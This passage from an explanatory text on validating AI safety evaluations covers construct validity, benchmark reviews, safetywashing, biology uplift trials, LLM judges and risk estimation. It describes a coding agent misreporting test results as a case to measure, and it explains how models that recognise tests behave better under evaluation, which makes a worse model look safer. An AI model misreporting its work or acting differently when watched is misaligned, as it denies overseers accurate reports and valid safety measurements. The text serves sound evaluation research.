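| 6. What are the metric and the measuring instrument? | A count of reported bugs, perhaps weighted by severity |
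| 7. What is the metric's natural scale? | At best a ranking, unless equal differences in bugs mean equal differences in quality |
| 8. How much do the readings vary? | People disagree about which reports are duplicates or too minor to count |
| 9. How is the attribute related to the metric's value? | No good model connects them; an excellent tester finds nothing in code that has no faults |
| 10. What side effects will the measure have? | Testers may chase easy bugs and neglect other useful work |

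Kaner and Bond identify question 9 as the question of construct validity. To answer it, an evaluator needs a model of how the attribute produces the number. Hardly anyone could say how much the count should rise if a tester became 20% better, or why. Likewise, nobody knows how far a refusal rate should move when a model becomes 20% more disposed to withhold harmful help.

Software engineers still have this argument. In *Making Software Metrics Useful*, Tempero and Ralph (2026) discuss cyclomatic complexity, a path count much like the one in Schlumberger's Project A. They accept it as a count of paths but not as a measure of complexity, because it is easy to find pairs of functions in which the one with more paths seems less complex. They recommend combining several indicators, each for a different facet of the construct, instead of searching for one best metric.

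### How benchmark authors handle validity

The largest study of these practices is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, used a language model to screen out irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks.

Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the phenomenon they were supposed to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that the reviewers considered widely agreed upon. The definitions in alignment benchmarks, of terms such as "harmlessness", were often contested. A contested definition isn't necessarily bad, and stating it at least tells readers what the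 score is meant to cover.

Benchmark developers often chose tasks for convenience. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available sources. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

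Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. This figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

The review has its own measurement problem. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on Brennan and Prediger's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is κ = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where p is the share of answers that match and k is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. This is well above chance, but it makes the decimal places in the review's percentages look too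 precise, especially for a judgment like "contested". The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which would exclude most of the tests in system cards. Its figures are best read as rough evidence about academic benchmarks.

### An illustrative example: defining an honest report

In the continuing illustration, the developer has to decide what an honest report is before it writes any tasks. Users are worse off with a false report whatever the cause, but the developer would fix a lie and a mistake in different ways. The evaluators therefore write a definition that separates them:

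> A report is honest if it doesn't state or imply anything about the agent's work that the agent was in a position to know was false. A report that leaves out a skipped step, a failed check or an unfinished part implies that there was none.

By this definition, an honest report can be false. If the testing software reports that all 40 tests passed but silently skipped six, an agent that repeats that result has made an honest error. But if the software showed two failures and the agent still reports 40 passes, the log looks the same whether the agent deceived the user or lost track of the result during an hour of work.

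To tell carelessness from deception, the evaluators restore the session to the moment before the report and ask the agent how many tests failed. If it correctly says "two", it could have told the user the truth. However, the question might draw the agent's attention to a result it had overlooked, which would make carelessness look like deception. An agent determined to deceive could also give the evaluators the same false answer it gave the user.

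The evaluators next draw 400 tasks at random from those that users have given the product and agreed to share. They leave 200 unchanged, alter 100 so that one of the usual checks can't run, and alter another 100 so that the agent can't complete the task. Both versions of the agent attempt all 400.

The impossible tasks prevent a more capable agent from looking more honest than it is. Suppose an old and a new version of an agent both lie about 20% of their failures. If the old version fails on 30% of the unchanged tasks and the new one on 10%, the old version will deceive the user in 6% of its reports and the new one in 2%. The new version seems three times as honest, but only because it fails less often. On the impossible tasks both versions always fail, so both deceive the user in 20% of their reports.

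The scoring rule has four steps:

1. A reviewer from outside the training team lists what the report states or implies about the work, and uses the log and a fresh run of the code to find any false claims that would matter to the user.
2. If a false claim agrees with everything the agent saw, the reviewer marks it as an honest error.
3. If it contradicts something the agent saw, the evaluators ask the direct question. A correct answer makes the claim a deception, and a wrong one makes it unresolved.
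4. A report with any deception counts as deceptive. The main metric is the share of deceptive reports, which the evaluators calculate separately for each type of task. They also publish the shares of reports with unresolved claims and honest errors.

Scoring whole reports stops an agent from hiding a lie among trivial truths. If the evaluators scored individual claims, one lie in a report with 50 claims would count as only 2%. But a longer report has more chances to contain an error. The evaluators calculate a separate rate for each of the three types of task. They deliberately made half of the tasks troublesome, so a combined rate would probably exaggerate how often ordinary users are deceived.

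This rule covers the developer's questions about false claims and undisclosed problems. For the question about unfinished tasks, the reviewer also records whether the first two sentences of the report make the failure clear. Answering the remaining question, whether users come away with false beliefs, requires readers. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off that applies here. Researchers can easily test how many bugs a new tool finds, but those bugs may be too hard to fix or may not matter. The success of a whole software project matters much more, but measuring a tool's effect on it could take years. The paper recommends measuring something between these two.

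False sentences in the coding agent's reports are easy to find, and the damage they eventually cause is very hard to trace. Readers' false beliefs fall between these in difficulty, so the evaluators give 100 of the reports to engineers who haven't seen the logs and ask each of them what the agent finished, what it checked and what still needs work.

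## Checking whether a metric measures what it claims

The developer in the illustration has a definition of honesty, 400 tasks and a scoring rule, but only its own reasoning to show that the resulting metric measures honesty. Careful reasoning can still produce a poor metric. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, used GQM to design an index of how trustworthy open-source software is. They took nine factors from the literature, derived 12 automatic measurements from them, and surveyed ten software developers to weight the factors. They then compared the index with an existing security rating, the OpenSSF Scorecard, across 92 popular packages. The correlation was only 0.396, so each rating accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other.

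Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the index takes some of its data from Scorecard, which probably raises the correlation. Scorecard is also a doubtful criterion. A study that Albrecht and Reitmann cite found more vulnerabilities in packages with higher ratings, perhaps because popular packages attract more scrutiny. The index gave identical scores when they ran it twice on some of the packages, which suggests it is reliable, but its scores could still be consistently wrong.

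### Scores that should and should not agree

Cronbach and Meehl argued from a whole pattern of correlations that a test measured anxiety. The latent factor model puts this kind of argument into mathematics. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why several scores rise and fall together. For one test and one factor, the model is

x = λf + e

x is an AI model's score on the test, f is the model's value on the factor, and the loading λ is how strongly the score depends on the factor. The error e covers chance and anything specific to that test, such as an awkward answer format.

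Suppose all scores and factors have mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. The correlation between two tests of the same factor is then the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂. If the tests measure different factors, the correlation is λ₁λ₂φ, where φ is the correlation between the factors.

For example, two honesty tests, A and B, might have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and two coding tests, C and D, might have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. The table gives the correlations for two values of φ.

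| Pair of tests | Honesty and coding ability barely related (φ = 0.2) | Honesty and coding ability almost the same (φ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty A, honesty B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Coding C, coding D | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Honesty A, coding C | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Honesty A, coding D | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Honesty B, coding C | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Honesty B, coding D | 0.11 | 0.50 |

When φ is 0.2, the honesty tests correlate with each other but hardly at all with the coding tests, so they have both convergent and discriminant validity. When φ is 0.9, test A correlates more strongly with either coding test than with test B, the other honesty test. An evaluator who calculated only the correlation between A and B would get 0.56 in both cases and could not tell the cases apart.

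Researchers normally work in the other direction, estimating the loadings from the correlations. The estimates show which scores move together, but the evaluator still has to decide what the factor represents. If both honesty tests favour short reports, a factor that the evaluator calls honesty may really be brevity.

### One big factor, or several

The largest study of this kind, Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used tests of ability. It analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions, on subjects from dates to sarcasm. Models that did well on one set usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared.

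An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size, meaning the number of parameters in each model. People have no parameter count, so the factor models that psychologists use have no place for one. Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects the factors and the factors affect the scores:

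f = w log n + ε, and x = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much each factor depends on size, ε is the part of a factor that size doesn't explain, and L is the table of loadings. Kearns also transformed the scores so that score follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases, because multiple-choice scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

Kearns compared this model with the ordinary factor model and an "observational scaling law". The scaling law summarises the scores with principal component analysis and uses the summary to predict further scores. It has no error term, so it treats the quirks of a particular test as part of a model's ability.

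The results don't clearly support Kearns's conclusion that the structured model beats both rivals. It did better than the ordinary factor model on two indices that weigh fit against complexity, but worse on the measures of fit alone. It also replaced the dominant factor with three sizeable ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But the ordinary factor model produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns fitted it to the transformed scores without any information about size, so the S-shaped curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

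To compare predictions, Kearns held out one set of questions at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that set, and predicted the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for the observational scaling law, and it did better on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single set. Both methods did far better than a prediction from size alone (error 3.56), so the scores contain a good deal of information besides size.

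Many of the 4,395 models in Kearns's sample are probably closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would. Kearns kept every model with complete results, while Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

None of the 19 sets tests safety, as Kearns points out. An evaluator applying the method to honesty tests would also benefit from making it stricter. Kearns let the software find the factors and interpreted them afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the evaluator says beforehand which tests should load on honesty and sets the other loadings to zero, so the data can contradict the theory. The predictions on GQM's abstraction sheet serve the same purpose.

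### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety test lacks discriminant validity if it mostly measures how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the same team, reports that around half had a high correlation. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, then present the increase as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

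Slope, meaning how much the safety score rises when capability rises, may be a better measure of this danger than correlation. A reader suggested it in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and one of the researchers replied that they had mainly used correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks. The two measures can rank benchmarks in opposite orders. Suppose that capability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Benchmark X has a correlation of 0.95 with capability, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Benchmark Y has a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 15 points. The slope is the correlation times the ratio of the benchmark's standard deviation to that of capability, so a 20-point gain in capability raises X by about 0.2 points and Y by 9. A developer that wanted to pass off capability as safety would choose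 Y, despite its lower correlation.

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety score is wrong. A more capable model may break fewer rules because it understands them better, which makes its users safer. Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals separable from general progress in capabilities. This makes sense for deciding which research to fund, since general progress will happen anyway. Someone deciding whether to release a model has less reason to care where its safety comes from.

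For that person, the useful check is whether the safety score adds anything to what the capability score already predicts. Suppose that a safety score s correlates at 0.8 with capability c and at 0.6 with safe behaviour in real use, u, while capability correlates at 0.7 with u. The partial correlation between s and u, which holds capability constant, is

(r_su − r_sc r_cu) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_cu²)) = (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.09

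The correlation of 0.6 looked respectable, but among equally capable models this safety test would say almost nothing about which ones are safe.

*Safetywashing* covers the benchmarks and models of 2024, and some later tests gave different results. PropensityBench's safety scores hardly correlated with general ability. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessors but did worse on OpenAI's alignment tests, so those tests can't be measuring only capability. These are individual cases rather than a repeat of the 2024 survey, but they fit its finding that some safety benchmarks correlate with capability and others don't, which is a reason to calculate the correlation for each new safety test.

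### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The best available criterion for a dangerous capability is a randomised trial in which novices attempt safe laboratory work that calls for similar skills. Such a trial became urgent in early 2025, when models began to outperform experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

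*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

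*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison done entirely on computers. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks. Ten alternated between working with and without language models, and the other 47 worked in only one of the two conditions.

| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | On-screen trial (Zhang and colleagues) |
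|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy on biology problems |
| Internet only | 6.6% (5 of 76) | About 5% |
| Internet and language models | 5.2% (4 of 77) | About 17% |
| Ratio | Risk ratio 0.79 | Odds ratio 4.16 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself slightly more than tripled. This is still a large effect, and these novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

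The laboratory result is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the interval is wide. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the interval is compatible with a true rate in the other group of about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

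Other results from the trial favour the models slightly. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without (p = 0.059). A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis devised after they saw the data, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

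Experts had expected higher success rates than the trial found. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for novices. They may have been right about the relative benefit of the models, because 27% is 2.25 times 12%, and the trial's interval extends to 2.62.

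### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagreed

A benchmark score measures a model working alone, but the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues found that models by themselves often outscored novices who were using them, so some of the models' ability was lost even in tasks done on a computer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next.

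Some of the rest of the gap came from how the trial scored an intermediate step, rather than from manual skill. In part of one task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, the trial counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to finish the task, so most people appeared to have failed at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

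The original rule measured whether the right items were on the list, not whether the person knew which ones to use. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Their reanalysis can't show that the people who chose wrongly would otherwise have succeeded, but it undermines the reassuring idea that a lack of hands-on skill will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become.

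The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from the two trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible for 2025 models. But the trials also differed in their tasks and participants, and some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them.

The laboratory trial is itself a proxy for AI's real-world effects. It supplied the materials, split the workflow into separate tasks and barred participants from studying at home. METR's post says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate those effects. The trial also gave participants a choice of models and measured the models' combined effect, so it provides only one comparison between benchmark scores and human performance. That is enough to refute the idea that an expert-level score guarantees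 a large benefit to novices, but measuring how much the benefit grows as scores rise would take a series of trials with different models.

METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial that the post describes. That trial cost $1.9 million, which the post compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The post identifies skilled staff as the main bottleneck.

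Trials on this scale are still rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model or a competitor's. Reflection used the result in its risk assessment but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant and that nobody had tested the plans in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of 157 participants that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned.

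Benchmark designers have tried to make their tasks more like laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, arguing in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that the charts and images chosen for scientific papers may be less ambiguous than what scientists see every day. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology and software, and its designers also confirmed that one model could run a laboratory robot. A novice with such a robot would need less manual skill, so a trial of people working by hand would be the wrong criterion for that threat.

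### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural evaluation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m in real use, recognises a fraction r of test situations as tests, and always behaves well when it does. If it is equally likely to recognise any test situation, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be m(1 − r). With m = 10% and r = 0.8, the measured rate is 2%. An older model that misbehaves 5% of the time and never recognises a test would score 5%, so the worse model would appear safer.

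The bias can also go the other way, because a model that believes it is in a simulation might break rules if it expects no real consequences. GPT-6 Astra's apparent awareness of being in a simulation therefore doesn't show on its own whether the rate of unsanctioned attacks the AI Security Institute measured was too high or too low.

One check is to compare the model's behaviour in transcripts where it mentions being tested with its behaviour in the rest. This can reveal a problem, but finding no difference is weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The situations that make a model suspicious may also be the ones that most tempt it to misbehave. A stronger check is to change only the signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or an empty inbox, while keeping the temptation the same. If the rate of misbehaviour changes, the metric partly measures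 how realistic the test looks. Evaluators can also replay tasks from real use, or compare test results with behaviour after release.

### Automated judges that score the wrong thing

When a language model grades the answers, it needs validating as much as the test does. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of such judges in safety-critical work, mostly medicine, and reports consistently low reliability where a judgment takes expert knowledge. In one study of questions about nuclear medicine, a language-model metric matched radiologists' rankings of answers more closely than simple word-matching metrics did, but its scores correlated only modestly with the radiologists' scores. Language-model judges seem to do better at sorting things into categories. Another study claims that the best models outperformed clinicians in a blinded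 assessment of 240 patient dialogues.

Omissions are especially difficult to measure. A judge that sees only a summary cannot detect what it leaves out, and Clegg and colleagues say the only current way to check is to compare the summary with the source by hand. Omissions also differ in severity. A patient who once had the chemotherapy drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels routinely used under anaesthetic. A judge that only counts omissions would treat leaving this drug history out of a risk assessment the same as leaving out a minor detail.

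A judge can look accurate and still distort a low rate. Suppose that it catches 90% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 2% of a model's reports are deceptive, the judge will flag 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, and almost three quarters of those flags will be false. If another model deceives twice as often, at 4%, the judge will flag 8.4%. A doubling of the true rate now looks like an increase of a quarter. Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can recover the true rate, p, from the flagged rate, q:

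p = (q − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

Estimating those error rates requires people to grade a sample of the same reports, including some that the judge passed, since any deceptions it missed will be among those. The error rates may also differ between models, for instance if the judge is more lenient towards fluent writing, so a correction based on an old model may not work for a new one.

Clegg and colleagues propose combining several weighted metrics and calling in a human reviewer when the evaluators disagree. This would catch many errors, but evaluators built on similar language models may well make the same mistake and so agree. Human reviewers should therefore also check some of the cases on which the evaluators agree.

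### An illustrative example: evidence for the honesty metric

In the continuing illustration, the developer wants to know whether its share of deceptive reports measures honesty. It has only two versions of the agent, too few to calculate a useful correlation. The evaluators therefore run the same tasks on 20 agents, including older versions, copies saved during training and products from other companies. Even with 20 agents, a correlation of 0.6 would have a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.2 to 0.8.

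Before they look at the results, they write down what would count for and against the metric.

| Check | Result that would support the metric | Result that would sink it or force a change |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers score the same 100 reports separately | They nearly always agree on which reports are deceptive | They often disagree about the same kind of claim |
| Compare the metric with the false beliefs of engineers who read only the reports | Agents with more deceptive reports leave readers with more false beliefs | No relationship, or the opposite one |
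| Compare it with a different honesty test, such as whether an agent admits that its search tool is disabled | A clear positive correlation | A correlation near zero |
| Compare deception on the impossible tasks with coding ability and length of report | Weak correlations | Either correlation is stronger than the one with the other honesty test |
| Compare failures that the evaluators engineered with failures that arose naturally | Similar rates of deception | Much less deception when the evaluators caused the failure |
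| Audit real sessions after release | The version that deceived less in the tests also deceives less in use | The order reverses |

A metric that fails a check may still support a narrower claim. If the metric doesn't correlate with the search-tool test, the developer could drop the broader claim about honesty and use the metric only to describe how often the agent misreports coding work. A strong correlation between coding ability and scores on the impossible tasks would be more worrying, because every agent fails those tasks. It might mean that more capable agents are more honest, or that they write false reports too subtle for the reviewers to catch. To investigate, the evaluators could plant falsehoods of varying subtlety in some reports and count how many the reviewers find.

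The developer checks for test recognition mainly by comparing engineered failures with natural ones, but the test set is too small for this comparison. An agent that fails on 10% of the 200 unchanged tasks produces only 20 natural failures, far fewer than real sessions provide.

For the audit, the developer takes a random sample of sessions that users have agreed to share and in which the log shows a failed or skipped check. Reviewers compare each report with the log. If the old version deceives users in 8% of such sessions and the new one in 4%, the developer needs about 550 sessions from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. User complaints would be a poor criterion because a user who believes a false report has no reason to complain, so an agent that became better at deceiving people might receive fewer complaints.

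## From a score to a risk estimate and a decision

If a well-validated metric shows that 6% of a coding agent's reports are deceptive, the developer still has to decide whether 6% is low enough. GQM handles this step with an interpretation model, a rule for combining the metrics and judging whether the team has met the goal. *GQM+Strategies* (2014) requires this rule in a complete measurement plan, though Basili, Heidrich and colleagues (2010) admit in *Linking Software Development and Business Strategy Through Measurement* that the original method left the rule implicit.

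Their example is a company that sells information online. It wants profit to grow by 10% a year and plans to achieve this with software releases that each add at least 5% more functionality. The company knows what each result would mean before it has any data. If profit reaches 1.1 times the first year's figure, the company has met its goal. If profit falls short and the releases were also too small, the strategy for producing them failed. If profit rises even though the releases were too small, the company was wrong about what drives its profit.

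AI evaluators mostly take their decision rule from developers' thresholds, which are usually based on what a model can do rather than how much harm to expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers have a practical reason to use capability thresholds because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. The paper suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but that requires a way to estimate how much risk a given level of capability poses.

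### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks provide only the first part of a risk estimate. A 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks examined which risks they covered, how they scored models and how they handled uncertainty. The reviewers searched conference proceedings and preprints for safety-related keywords, filtered the results by hand and coded the benchmarks in batches. After the first 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in further batches of 10 to 15, so they stopped at 210.

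The reviewers found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks tested only for known risks, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 graded how severe a failure was, and only 14 of those based the grades on a principled framework. Nearly all (94%) included some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but usually just in a disclaimer. The percentages are rough, as the reviewers acknowledge. Their stopping rule made them less likely to miss a common type of flaw, but it doesn't make the 210 benchmarks a representative sample.

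### Weighting failures by how often they come up

A refusal rate describes what happens once someone has made a harmful request. To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers in real use, the reviewers multiply the failure rate by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The prevalence data come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations that its creators checked with OpenAI's moderation software. The table applies the formula to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

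| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 0.00009 | 95 |
| Hate | 68.2% | 0.14% | 0.00045 | 445 |
| Violence | 48.9% | 0.79% | 0.00404 | 4,037 |
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 0.02965 | 29,650 |

GPT-4o refused violent and sexual requests at nearly the same rate, but the risk estimate for sexual content is seven times as high because people request it more often. Accounting for severity could reverse the order of the categories. A self-harm failure would have to be about 310 times as bad as a sexual-content failure for the two categories to do equal harm, and that ratio isn't absurd if a self-harm failure could contribute to a death.

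The formula also assumes that a model refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, and that any answer other than a refusal is a failure. The second assumption is especially doubtful for self-harm, where a person in distress may need a careful answer much more than a refusal.

OpenAI tested how well WildChat predicts real use by comparing the rates of various undesirable behaviours in WildChat conversations with the rates in its own products. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations from one that happens once in a million, but not to choose between two similar models.

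A developer with access to recent conversations can avoid the weighting by removing the old model's reply from a real conversation and having the new model write another. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Harmful requests appear about as often in the simulation as they do in real use, and OpenAI can check its forecasts after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, while a set of deliberately challenging prompts did so in only 54%. Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and online services that the simulation has to imitate.

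Estimates of exposure can depend more on a product's popularity than on its behaviour. The reviewers ran their own test of how models respond to US teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because the reviewers put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health official deciding where to intervene would want the burden estimates, while the rates of inadequate replies would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

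### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

The reviewers also used one benchmark score to estimate a financial loss. They imagined a platform with 1,000 daily users and estimated how much it might pay each year because people had tricked its model into infringing copyright.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | Ten per user per day |
| Share that are jailbreaks seeking copyrighted material | 1% | Jailbreaks of every kind in WildChat |
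| Share of these that succeed | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's result on HarmBench, a benchmark that includes jailbreaks |
| Share of successes that lead to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Cost of each case | $31,591 | 202 US awards of statutory damages, 2011–2020 |

This gives 36,500 attempts, 219 successes, 0.44 paid cases and a cost of about $14,000 a year. The reviewers round the factors to powers or half powers of ten and get about $10,000.

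Most of the uncertainty comes from the damages. Awards range from $345 to $2.9 million within two standard deviations of the central value on a logarithmic scale. With those figures, the formula gives estimates from about $150 to $1.3 million a year.

The central value is also too low to use for calculating expected cost. It comes from averaging the logarithms of the awards, so it is close to a typical award, but a few huge awards make the ordinary average much higher. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with standard deviation σ = 2.26 in natural logarithms, as the reviewers' range implies, the ordinary average is 31,591 × e^(σ²/2), or about $400,000. The expected liability is then nearly $180,000 a year, even though the platform would pay nothing in about two years out of three.

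The estimate of prevalence is also weak, because the reviewers had no reliable figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright and so counted all of them. If only one in a hundred does, the risk estimate falls a hundredfold. However, the count leaves out people who ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

Only the 0.6% comes from a safety evaluation, and a more accurate benchmark would hardly make the total more accurate. For someone choosing between two models for the same platform, though, the other factors mostly cancel out. If one model fails twice as often, its expected liability is twice as high, whatever the damages are.

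Researchers have no court records for catastrophes, so they ask experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, in which experts estimated probabilities from results on a benchmark of hacking exercises. For instance, an expert who learned that a model could solve a certain exercise might increase their estimate of the chance of success at one step of an attack by 5%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses such judgments in a fuller calculation. It starts with the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, represents each expert's uncertainty as a range of values, and draws repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution for the overall risk.

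### How many trials a claim needs

The failure rate is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of trials. The 95% upper bound of about 3/n applies only when none of the n independent trials fails. When some do, the upper bound is the highest true rate that would still produce that many failures or fewer at least 5% of the time. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of bound for automated graders.

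To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 trials if none fail, or 4,700 if one fails. The developer has to choose the number beforehand, because testing more after each failure until the bound looks good enough reduces the confidence below 95%.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures a product will have by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. The paper repeats this calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer that should have been a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. An expected number of failures is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

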